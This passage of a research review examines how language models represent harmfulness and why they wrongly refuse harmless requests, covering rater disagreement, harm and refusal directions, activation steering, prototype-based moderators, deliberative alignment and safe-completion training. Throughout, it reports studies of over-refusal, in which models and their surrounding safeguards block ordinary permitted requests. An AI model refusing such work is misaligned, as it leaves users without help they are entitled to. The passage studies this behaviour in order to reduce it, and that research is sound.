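In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) combined these ratings with a larger set from India and the United States and analysed all 101,286. Their simplest model splits each rating into how strict the rater is, how unsafe the conversation is, and a remainder that neither explains. The published figures imply that differences between raters account for roughly 28% of the variation, differences between conversations for 32%, and the remainder for 40%.

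That 40% is an upper estimate of the noise in individual ratings, because it also includes people's sincere reactions to particular conversations. In one, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded enthusiastically. 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called this unsafe. A model that gives each rater a single level of strictness can't capture such a difference. But some of the 28% may come from careless habits, such as choosing "safe" whenever in doubt.

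Most of the stable differences between raters are individual rather than demographic. When Homan and colleagues added race, gender, age and education to their model, as well as combinations of race with the other three, the spread between individual raters hardly shrank. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *PluriHarms*, where 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

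Individual differences were nevertheless consistent enough to predict. Given 100 of one person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the group's average ratings instead, the error was 0.254, a gap that random disagreement couldn't produce.

The ratings also contain plenty of noise. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) checked 19 raters who had judged the same items twice, and 11 of them contradicted themselves at least ten times. Among cases where people gave identical content different scores, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) attributed 57% to the absence of any real opinion. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work, and no exact division seems possible with the current data.

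Some disagreement arises because people apply different standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disputes over the safety of mental health chatbots to experts' different professional frameworks. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three human annotators disagreed about whether the user's intent counted as non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three models that read the same detailed definitions disagreed in only 84. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38. Detailed rules may make judgements more consistent, but the models might also make the same mistakes.

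Models disagree too, especially where people do. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the examples in one dataset. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that disagreement among raters was a better predictor of how well models matched their labels than the raters' demographic groups were. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. A model may therefore hesitate over a borderline request because the request is ambiguous, whatever kind of category the model has learned.

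### Harmfulness is not typicality

None of the sources consulted here compares refusal with human ratings of how typical a harm is while holding severity fixed. The *PluriHarms* ratings come closest, but they measure harmfulness rather than typicality. People gave higher scores to prompts involving crime, self-harm and harm to children, and lower scores to those involving psychological or social harm. This pattern resembles Schein and Gray's template of a visible injury to a vulnerable victim, but people may consider the higher-scoring harms more severe.

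If people also rated these prompts for typicality, researchers could compare prompts that are equally harmful but differ in typicality, and collect many answers to each from the same model. The set would suit a study of hesitation better than one of clear mistakes, because Li, Mire and colleagues aimed to take only 3% of the prompts from the two most harmful of their 11 levels.

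## How models represent harm internally

Language models learn thousands of categories besides harm, and psychologists have collected typicality ratings for some of them. If a model's hidden states reflect how typical a robin is as a bird, it is more plausible that they also reflect how typical fraud is as a harm.

### Typicality in ordinary categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items from the experiments of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. The team used a standard clustering method to group the items by their representations in each model, with as many groups as there were human categories. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 in the models' input layers and about 0.55 at each model's best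 layer. Model size mattered little, and BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the representation of each item, such as *robin*, and that of its category's name, such as *bird*. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. In most models, the rank correlation between these similarities and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The layers that best sorted items into categories tracked typicality even less well than the input layers did.

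This is weaker evidence against prototypes than it seems. The category's name may lie far from the average of its members, because people write *bird* when they don't know or care which species they saw, so the word appears in different sentences from *robin*. Measuring each bird's distance from the average of all the birds would have been a better test. The study also doesn't try to choose between prototype and exemplar theories, and it deals with single words, whereas a request is at least a sentence.

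Models do better when researchers ask them about typicality directly. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with those of human participants at 0.60 to 0.64. A 2021 experiment that tested earlier models on statements like "football is a sport" found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.41.

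In a harder test, conducted in Italian, Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 people to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses, and ranked the answers by how readily people gave them. For each thing, they checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence about the example people gave most readily than to the same sentence about the one they gave least readily. Llama 3.1 70B did so for 73% of the categories in which people had named few examples and 61% of those in which they had named many, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models listed examples, the best one's top example matched people's only a quarter of the time.

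A model may therefore encode some information about typicality without placing typical items near the category's name, although these studies used different models and measures. Similarly, a model might have a typicality gradient for harm even if a researcher found none in the distances between its hidden states.

Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of pretraining. Its match with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and improved only slowly afterwards. Ordinary categories can evidently form during pretraining, without safety training or any other later training. A category of harm could form the same way, but this experiment didn't include one.

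### How to compute a harm direction

Most studies of harm inside models start from one calculation. A researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and averages each set:

harm direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

The resulting direction is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. A request's position along this direction can serve as a measure of harm. The researcher can also add a multiple of the direction to the model's hidden states while it processes a request, a form of activation steering, and see whether the reply changes.

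In the earlier worked example, the refused cases centred on (0.9, 0.8) and the answered cases on (0.1, 0.2), so the direction between them is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying by 20, which is twice the constant c, gives 16 and 12, the weights that the nearest-centre rule put on wording and harm. A harm direction therefore weights features in the same proportion as a two-centre prototype rule but has no cut-off. It also reflects any bias in the examples, such as the extra weight on wording here.

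Such a direction exists whether or not the model uses it. A researcher could compute a gardening direction by subtracting the model's average activation on cooking questions from its average activation on gardening questions, and it would probably separate new questions on the two topics quite well.

Steering gives stronger evidence because it changes what the model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that adding one "refusal direction" to a model's internal state makes it refuse harmless instructions, such as a request to list three health benefits of yoga. Later steps in the model must therefore respond to changes along that direction. But a model that had learned a linear boundary, with no stored average, would respond the same way, and so would one that compares two centres. Only a model with a single centre for harm should become less likely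 to refuse when steering moves its state well past that centre. This is hard to test because steering that strong also makes the model's text incoherent.

### One centre or many

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear probe for each kind, a simple classifier that puts a weight on every number in the hidden state, to tell ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary instructions. The weights of each probe form a direction, and the 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of them by the team's measure. This looks like good evidence that the model has one general category of harm.

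The choice of harmless prompts weakens this evidence. They came from Alpaca, the general training set, and didn't match the harmful prompts in topic or style. Every probe also seems to have used the same ten harmless prompts. If so, each direction would be the sum of a shared part, which points from the Alpaca prompts to the harmful prompts as a whole, and a part specific to that kind of harm. If the shared part were five times as long as each specific part, and the specific parts were unrelated to one another, a single direction would account for 96% of the total, even though each kind of harm still had a part of its own.

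The shared part may contain harm, but it may also contain any other difference between the two collections. The 55 "harms" include tax planning and retirement planning, because the collection treats tailored financial advice as something a model should refuse. A direction that tax planning shares with weapons and racial hate may well reflect how the collection's questions are written. The words that Shah and colleagues' probes scored highest for weapons included *terrorism* and *security*, but also *Halifax*, *Fairfield* and *the*. The probes' average accuracy fell from 90% on prompts like those in training to 65% on prompts from two other collections.

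The model also represents the difference between the two collections along more than one direction. The team removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a second set of probes on what was left, and these were still highly accurate.

Matched pairs give a cleaner comparison. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, wrote harmful and harmless prompts with the same form and nearly the same topic. In one pair, a user asks how to file their own tax refund correctly, or how to claim someone else's with a stolen ID. There were 100 pairs for each of 11 kinds of harm and another 100 drawn from all of them. The team computed a direction from each set, then removed from every specific direction the part that it shared with the general one:

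category part = v − (v · g)g

Here v is the direction for one kind of harm, g is the general direction scaled to a length of 1, and v · g is how far v extends along g. If g were (1, 0) and the direction for fraud were (3, 1), the category part for fraud would be (0, 1).

If a single centre accounted for all harm, these leftovers should contain only subject matter. Adding the one for fraud might make a harmless request seem to be about fraud, but shouldn't make it seem harmful. Park and colleagues added each leftover to the states of harmless requests in three models and asked each model whether the request could cause harm. The answers changed little or not at all for fraud, malware and financial advice. In all three models, they changed the most for adult content and for a combined category of hate, harassment and violence. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations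 had smaller effects. Ranking the 11 categories by effect gave nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

The result for adult content is less surprising than the one for hate. The two prompts in a matched pair are supposed to share a topic, but the published example for adult content pairs a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, so the explicit content is both the topic and the reason for refusing. In the example for hate, both prompts are requests for a post about an ethnic group, but only one insults the group.

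Each push also had the same length for every category, regardless of the leftover's length, so the experiment shows what a model would do if the category part were large, but not how much that part contributes in ordinary requests. The team kept only pairs that the model had handled correctly, which left out the borderline and atypical cases that matter most to the prototype hypothesis.

Pushing the state along a category part, which had nothing in common with the general harm direction at that layer, usually moved the state towards the general direction in later layers, more than random pushes did. Separate signals for hate, violence and other harms may therefore feed into a common one. This would fit the weaker version of the hypothesis, in which each kind of harm has its own centre, but separate sets of surface cues could feed a common signal just as well.

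A larger increase in judgements of harm also did not always come with more refusals. In the Qwen model, the category part for hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The part for illegal activity raised judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

### Requests that a model considers harmless but refuses

That separation is the main finding of Zhao and colleagues, who compared the model's internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input. At each position, they computed one centre for harmful requests the model had refused and another for harmless requests it had answered. They then checked which centre the model's mistakes were closer to.

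When the model went on to make a mistake, its internal state at the end of the request still tended to match the request's true category. Harmless requests that it refused were closer to the other harmless requests, and harmful requests that it answered were closer to the other harmful ones. By the end of the input, the pattern had reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. The model seems to have represented the harmfulness of these requests fairly accurately and then responded in a way that didn't match.

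Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals do different things by following each harmless request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Pushing the model's internal states along the harm direction changed many replies from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place.

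The harm result is the more informative of the two. "No" is the more refusal-like reply, so a push towards refusal would favour it whether or not the model represented the request as harmful. If the harm direction were just another refusal direction, it should have favoured "No" as well, but it favoured the other reply. *HARC* (2026) also describes harm and refusal as separable directions, and proposes a training method that ties them together.

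This is a problem for the prototype hypothesis's fourth claim, that comparison with a centre causes both errors. If a wrongly refused request sits nearer the harmless centre than the harmful one, a model using a nearest-centre rule at that token would have answered it. The resemblance that leads to the refusal would have to act later, or on something other than harm. However, Karne found low harm readings for softly worded harmful requests that Gemma answered, which suggests that the model had missed the harm. Both findings could be right, because Zhao and colleagues used plainly worded requests. A model may correctly recognize whether a plain request is harmful and still mishandle it, but fail to recognize the harm in an indirect one.

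Other researchers have found that models represent wrongly refused requests much more like harmful ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions, then applied them to 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that models tend to refuse. The probes labelled most of these as malicious. The team also converted the model's internal states at each layer into the words it was closest to producing. For the wrongly refused prompts, these were a mixture of "sure" and "unfortunately".

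Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, reduced the final layer's states to two dimensions and plotted them. Harmless, harmful and wrongly refused prompts formed separate clusters, and the wrongly refused prompts often lay near the boundary between the other two. Many of the 80,000 prompts in the full OR-Bench set lay among the ordinary harmless ones, which fits the low refusal rates the team reports for the set.

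The choice of token may explain much of the conflict. Both studies used the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that states group by whether the model refuses. A prompt the model is about to refuse should have a state close to those of other refused prompts, so its position is weak evidence of whether the model represents it as harmful.

The training prompts may explain more of it. OR-Bench's harmless prompts cover the same subjects as harmful ones, while Alpaca's mostly don't. A probe that had learned to recognize sensitive subjects would therefore label OR-Bench prompts as malicious without measuring harm. The probe also had only two labels, so its output couldn't show an intermediate position. The plots can show one, but two dimensions leave out a lot. In one model that Zhang and colleagues examined, the first two dimensions held 47% of the variation in the final layer.

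A better study would train the probe on matched pairs and test it on the same wrongly refused prompts at both the last token of the request and the last token of the input. If the probe classified these prompts as harmful only at the end of the input, they would resemble harmful prompts mostly because the model refuses both.

### What refusal depends on

If a model recognizes harm separately from refusing it, it may also learn the two at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3-7B through 25 stages of pretraining and later training. He used three collections of morally loaded and neutral texts (short stories, fables and everyday statements) to compute three directions that together represent moral content, and he also computed a refusal direction.

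The moral directions formed early in pretraining. After only 1,000 steps, their cosine similarity to the fully pretrained version was 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and reinforcement learning hardly changed them further. The base model had at most a weak precursor of the refusal direction. The closest counterpart, computed from harmful and harmless requests, had a similarity of only 0.155 to the final version, about twice what chance would produce.

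This is evidence against the origin claim only if moral content includes the category of harm, and the two overlap only partly. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, most of the harm direction lay outside the moral directions. Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence against the claim. They found that harmful requests and their lookalikes already resemble each other before safety training.

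Reblitz-Richardson then tested which parts of OLMo's hidden states affect refusal, using 42 matched pairs of requests with opposite outcomes. Copying the whole hidden state from one request into the other shifts the model's refusal signal. The copy can also be limited to the part of the state that lies along the strongest 1, 3, 8 or 16 moral directions. The table shows how much of the whole-state effect remained with each limited copy, for refusal and for a similar signal of whether the model approves or disapproves of an act.

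| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral content continued to change moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter of the full effect. Copying the harm direction alone produced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what the model has learned about right and wrong.

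The conclusion is plausible but not secure. With 42 pairs, the difference between the two columns could be due to chance, and the paper estimates that about 140 pairs would settle it. The harm direction also leaves two-thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained. Something else in the requests matters, possibly surface cues, the kind of task or another aspect of harm that this direction misses.

Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, because its refusal and moral judgement seem to share much of their basis. At a layer where the paper could compare Llama and OLMo fairly, moral content carried 85% of the effect on Llama's refusal and 79% of the effect on its moral judgement. In OLMo, the figures were 43% and 53%, a smaller gap than in the table. An intervention that weakened refusal also lowered Llama's accuracy on questions of moral judgement from 75% to 60%, but barely affected OLMo's or Qwen's. The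 result for Qwen was unclear. GPT-OSS seemed to depend on harm, but the study only measured how similar its refusal and harm directions were and didn't copy states between requests.

This variety is a reason not to assume that all language models represent harm in the same way. Different developers' safety training may connect refusal to different things, even in models with similar underlying knowledge.

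The same study includes a severity ladder, a set of requests at five levels where the form of the task stays roughly constant while the aim gets worse. In the published example, the lowest-level request is for help with a monthly budget, the middle one is for help keeping cash deposits below a reporting threshold, and the highest is for help laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. On either a prototype or a severity account, refusals should become more common at higher levels.

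OLMo's refusal rate hardly changed across the five levels: 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17%, apparently none or one of six requests at each level. It does refuse other harmful requests, including 62% of a separate set in the same paper. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the flat result as a sign that OLMo responds more to the surface of a harmful request than to its intent, which would fit the cue account. With so few requests per level, the result could also mean that OLMo refuses less often on the subjects these requests happened to cover.

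The other models behaved differently. GPT-OSS switched abruptly between answering and refusing, and gave a mixture of the two for only 5.6% of the harmful requests. Llama refused nine out of ten harmful requests overall, but near its boundary, where the study divided the ladder into finer steps, it refused 40% to 70% of requests at each of three neighbouring steps.

The ladder varies severity, but typicality and wording change along with it. Laundering money is a more typical crime than splitting up deposits, and words like "launder" and "illegal" appear only at the top of the example. Severity also doesn't seem to explain much of why Llama refuses. Four directions built from the ladder captured 21% of the moral content that pushed Llama towards refusing, slightly less than the 24% captured by four directions built from positive and negative sentiment.

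### Classifiers that measure distance from an average

Some researchers have built prototypes on purpose. The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, which Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, decides whether a request is harmful by comparing its hidden states with the average of many safe requests and the average of many harmful ones. It measures Mahalanobis distance:

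d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is the request's hidden state, μ is the average for one class, and Σ is a table of how much each number in the state varies and how the numbers vary together. The ᵀ turns the first list of differences from a column into a row for the multiplication. Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the table, and it makes a gap count for more where states normally vary little. With only one number, the formula gives the gap in standard deviations, so a gap of 2 counts as 0.5 if the standard deviation is 4, and as 4 if it is 0.5.

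The method uses the same Σ for both classes, so the boundary, where a request is equally far from both averages, is flat, like the straight line in the worked example. This prototype classifier is therefore also a linear classifier. (The published formula for turning distances into probabilities is missing a minus sign, so as printed it would assign a request to the class it resembles less.) A final step combines the results from several layers, using a learned weight for each.

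Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the method with guard models on eight sets of safe and harmful prompts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The method averaged 90.2 with OLMo 2's hidden states, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard and 79.6 for Llama Guard 3. It scored 96.9 on XSTest. It needed only about 1,000 examples to become competitive.

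A simpler version measured ordinary straight-line distance to each average, as the earlier worked example did. It was much less accurate:

| Version | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance, last layer | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

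The first two rows use the same averages and differ only in how they measure distance from them. The differences between harmful and harmless requests are apparently small compared with other variation in the model's representations, and a plain comparison with the centre gives that other variation too much influence. Two researchers testing whether refusal falls with distance from typical harm could therefore use the same averages and reach different answers because they measured distance differently.

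These scores show that two averages and a measure of spread are enough to separate most harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's hidden states. They don't show that the model makes this comparison when it refuses or complies. They also don't test typicality, because they record only which side of the boundary a request falls on, so a harmful request just over the boundary counts as much as one at the centre of the category.

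The same averages could support a more direct test. Two requests can be equally far along the line between the safe and harmful averages, but one can lie much further from the line itself. A linear classifier treats them alike, and so does a two-centre rule with equal spreads. If the model refused the request further from the line less often, with severity and wording held constant, that would be evidence that it represents a region of typical harm and not just a boundary.

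Chrabąszcz and colleagues also applied the method to copies of OLMo 2 saved during training, which gives some evidence about where the category comes from. The average score rose from 54 to 72 between one billion and 40 billion tokens of pretraining, gained another 6 points over the rest of pretraining, and then 10 more with supervised fine-tuning. The lowest scores are poor, since flagging every request would score 67 on an evenly balanced set. But by the end of pretraining, before the model had learned to refuse, its states already separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well. In a separate comparison of four models, the base versions did adequately on prompts like those used to compute the averages, but their scores dropped further on unfamiliar prompts than those of the fine-tuned versions. Later training seems to make an existing distinction more general.

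*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a guard only on safe text. The guard learns what acceptable requests normally look like and flags anything that differs enough from them, without learning what harm typically looks like. The researchers report state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks, including tests of over-refusal, and up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialized safety models. A version trained only on English also worked in more than 14 languages.

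A system built around typicality can therefore be highly accurate without a centre for harm. The two designs should make different mistakes, which average scores can hide. A guard that measures departure from safe text should tend to flag harmless requests that are merely strange, and it might pass a fraud worded like ordinary office correspondence. A guard that measures closeness to average harm should handle the strange requests better, unless they resemble a typical crime, but it could miss the same fraud.

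## Written rules, reasoning and current deployed models

If a model makes mistakes because it compares requests with earlier examples, teaching it to reason from a written policy should help. A policy can state what makes a request harmful, which gives the model grounds for answering the Python question and refusing the quietly worded fraud. Some mistakes may remain, since people in Allen and Brooks's experiments who knew the rule still misclassified animals that looked like ones they had practised on.

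### Teaching a model to recall the policy

OpenAI's method is called deliberative alignment, and the company used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or working, before it replies. Yuan and colleagues, who built their own method on top of this one, describe the steps:

1. Every training request belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and every category has a written specification of which answers are safe.
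2. The developers give a reasoning model the request and the specification for its category, and tell it to consult the specification before answering.
3. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, decides whether to comply or refuse, and replies.
4. A judge model, which can also see the specification, filters out examples with unsafe answers.
5. The developers remove the specification and fine-tune the model to produce the same chain of thought and reply from the request alone.
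6. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model according to whether it refused correctly.

After the fifth step, the model has to remember the policy. Each refusal it learns from includes reasoning about that particular request, and the same kind of reasoning reduced over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiments.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and reported that o1 made fewer of both errors than the older GPT-4o. o1 resisted more attempts to draw out harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. But GPT-4o wasn't a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of reasoning in general.

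Finding the relevant part of the policy is easier in training than in use, because the developers supply the specification that fits each request when they generate the training examples. Real users' requests come without one, so the deployed model has to identify which part of the policy applies, if any. If it does this by resemblance to the requests it was trained on, it could have learned a rule perfectly and still fail to apply it to an unusual case.

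Yuan and colleagues published an example in which o3 received two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One was phrased as an engineering problem, and the other opened by asking how to light the material. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. In the published extracts from its chain of thought, it treated the first prompt as a technical calculation and mentioned the weapons policy only for the second.

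This is a single pair, chosen to illustrate a weakness. Pyrotechnics also have ordinary uses, so either reply might be defensible alone, but giving both is hard to defend when the information is the same. o3 seems to have followed the policy only when the wording led it to recall the policy. Similarity and rules may therefore work together, with similarity determining which rule a model considers.

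Reasoning without a policy has had mixed results. It reduced over-refusal in *Think Before Refusal* with no loss of safety, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 7B often gave harmful replies in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit. Karne's policy-reading guard depended less on wording than the other guards, but it missed more of the blunt requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models, which suggests that training on a policy can leave older tendencies in place.

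A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same requests and final replies. One copy's chains of thought would cite the policy, and the other's would be just as long but wouldn't mention it. If the policy matters, the first copy should do better even on harmful requests unlike any in training.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse a prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing "or too closely resembled" one that did. Some of the over-refusal in earlier OpenAI models may therefore have followed from the rule itself rather than from a mistake in learning it.

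The newer policy restricts replies that would make harm materially easier to carry out. A model may describe in general terms how car thieves work but may not give usable instructions. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, teaches this policy. It keeps the fine-tuning procedure of deliberative alignment but gives the model three options instead of two: a direct answer, a safe and general answer, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives.

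The larger change is in reinforcement learning, where two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1. One scores how well the reply keeps to the policy (s) and the other how helpful it is (h). The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer way to reach the same goal. The invented scores below show what the formula encourages when a request could serve either a good or a bad purpose.

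| Reply | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General answer without usable detail | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Full answer, minor violation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full answer, severe violation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For a harmless request, an ordinary full answer is also safe, so it earns the highest reward, while a flat refusal earns very little. The formula therefore discourages over-refusal too. A minor violation lowers the reward less than a severe one. If a model trained this way gives less and less detail as requests become more dangerous, it is doing what its developers intended, and the gradual change is weak evidence about whether it has a graded category of harm.

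Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment, training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in the kind of safety training they received. They also compared two released models, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is more realistic, but it shows less about what caused any difference in results because the models differ in many other respects.

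The test prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT conversations. A reasoning model labelled each one benign, malicious or dual-use (the user's purpose was unclear and a detailed answer could be misused). Every model replied to each prompt four times, and an automatic grader checked the replies against the policy.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other two kinds of prompt. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Since the controlled experiment showed no similar gain on malicious prompts, much of GPT-5's gain on them probably came from differences between the models other than safe-completion training.

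Dual-use requests are a useful test because a model can't get them right by classifying the request. The wording of a plainly harmless or plainly malicious prompt usually points to the correct reply, so a model could do well on these with a rule, a prototype or a list of alarming words. A dual-use prompt has both an innocent and a harmful reading, and whether the reply is safe depends on how much it reveals. The controlled result is consistent with the idea that judging the answer avoids mistakes that come from judging the request.

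However, dual-use requests are not the same as atypical ones. The grader inferred intent from the prompt alone and tended to label doubtful cases malicious. A harmful request in mild language could get any of the three labels, depending on how well the wording hid its purpose.

OpenAI also asked people to compare the replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing the company's policy or knowing which model wrote which reply.

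| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety. On malicious prompts in the controlled experiment, the automatic helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. However, a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with general safety information scores 2, so a model can gain a whole point just by adding that information to its refusals.

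When the newer models failed, their replies were usually less harmful. Another test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones that looked dangerous. The team rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

These results show that a developer can reduce the harm from misreading a request without necessarily correcting the misreading. GPT-5 might still classify requests by their resemblance to typical harms and reveal less when it is wrong. It could also have learned a prototype of a harmful *answer*. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found surface shortcuts in guards that label answers, so judging the reply instead of the request doesn't remove the problem.

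Wording still matters under the new policy. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even if the information would otherwise be allowed. A higher refusal rate for blunt requests is therefore partly what OpenAI asks for.

### What developers report about current models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.2 card that its standard safety tests had become relatively saturated. It had added tests called Production Benchmarks, built from difficult user conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well.

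OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same kind of benchmark. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety evaluations. It also handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer unnecessary or judgmental warnings. This is evidence that Astra is better at distinguishing harmful and harmless requests, because a stricter threshold alone would have increased refusals of both.

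Another set of tests in the card covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, so a model has to combine signs from several messages to recognize it. OpenAI reports significant gains on these tests too, both with and without a system that supplies safety information from the user's other conversations. These tests come closest in the card to covering atypical harm, although self-harm and violence are themselves among the most typical subjects.

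In its card for Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on subjects covered by its usage policy, on user wellbeing, and on bias. It also reports that some replies in discussions of suicide and self-harm were worse than before, and that a change to claude.ai's system prompt largely fixed the problem. If written instructions were enough to improve the replies, the models probably already had most of the knowledge they needed, which fits the account in which a model doesn't always use the knowledge it has.

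These figures and descriptions can't be used to rank developers, because each company uses its own prompts, policy and graders. A benchmark built from one company's failures is hard for that company's models by design, but it might be easy or hard for another company's model for unrelated reasons. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks without the separate classifiers that protect the deployed service, so the rates measure the model's behavior alone, not what a user would see.

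OpenAI advises against comparing new scores even with those in its own earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. The scores in the GPT-5.2 card count replies that were not unsafe, while those in the Astra card cover the model's actions as well as its words. Jordan's tests are better for comparing companies because they used the same prompts and judges for all the models.

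The benchmarks also don't estimate how often errors happen in ordinary use. To estimate this before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations broadly representative of recent use of the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. This avoids selecting for failures, but representative conversations contain few examples of rare harms, so a model could do well on them and still make serious errors on those harms.

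### False alarms from safeguards around the model

Jordan's results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that much of the over-refusal that users encounter in current systems comes from separate classifiers and not from the main model. The distinction is clearer in Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos but has additional safeguards for biology and computer security.

When one of these safeguards triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that more than 95% of early sessions involved no switch to the older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent testers, who found much higher rates of switching.

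| Source of the figure | How often the safeguards intervened | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | under 5% | user sessions |
| Artificial Analysis, a testing firm | about 8% | tasks in an index of ten tests |
| Vals AI, a testing firm | nearly 100% | biology and computer security questions |

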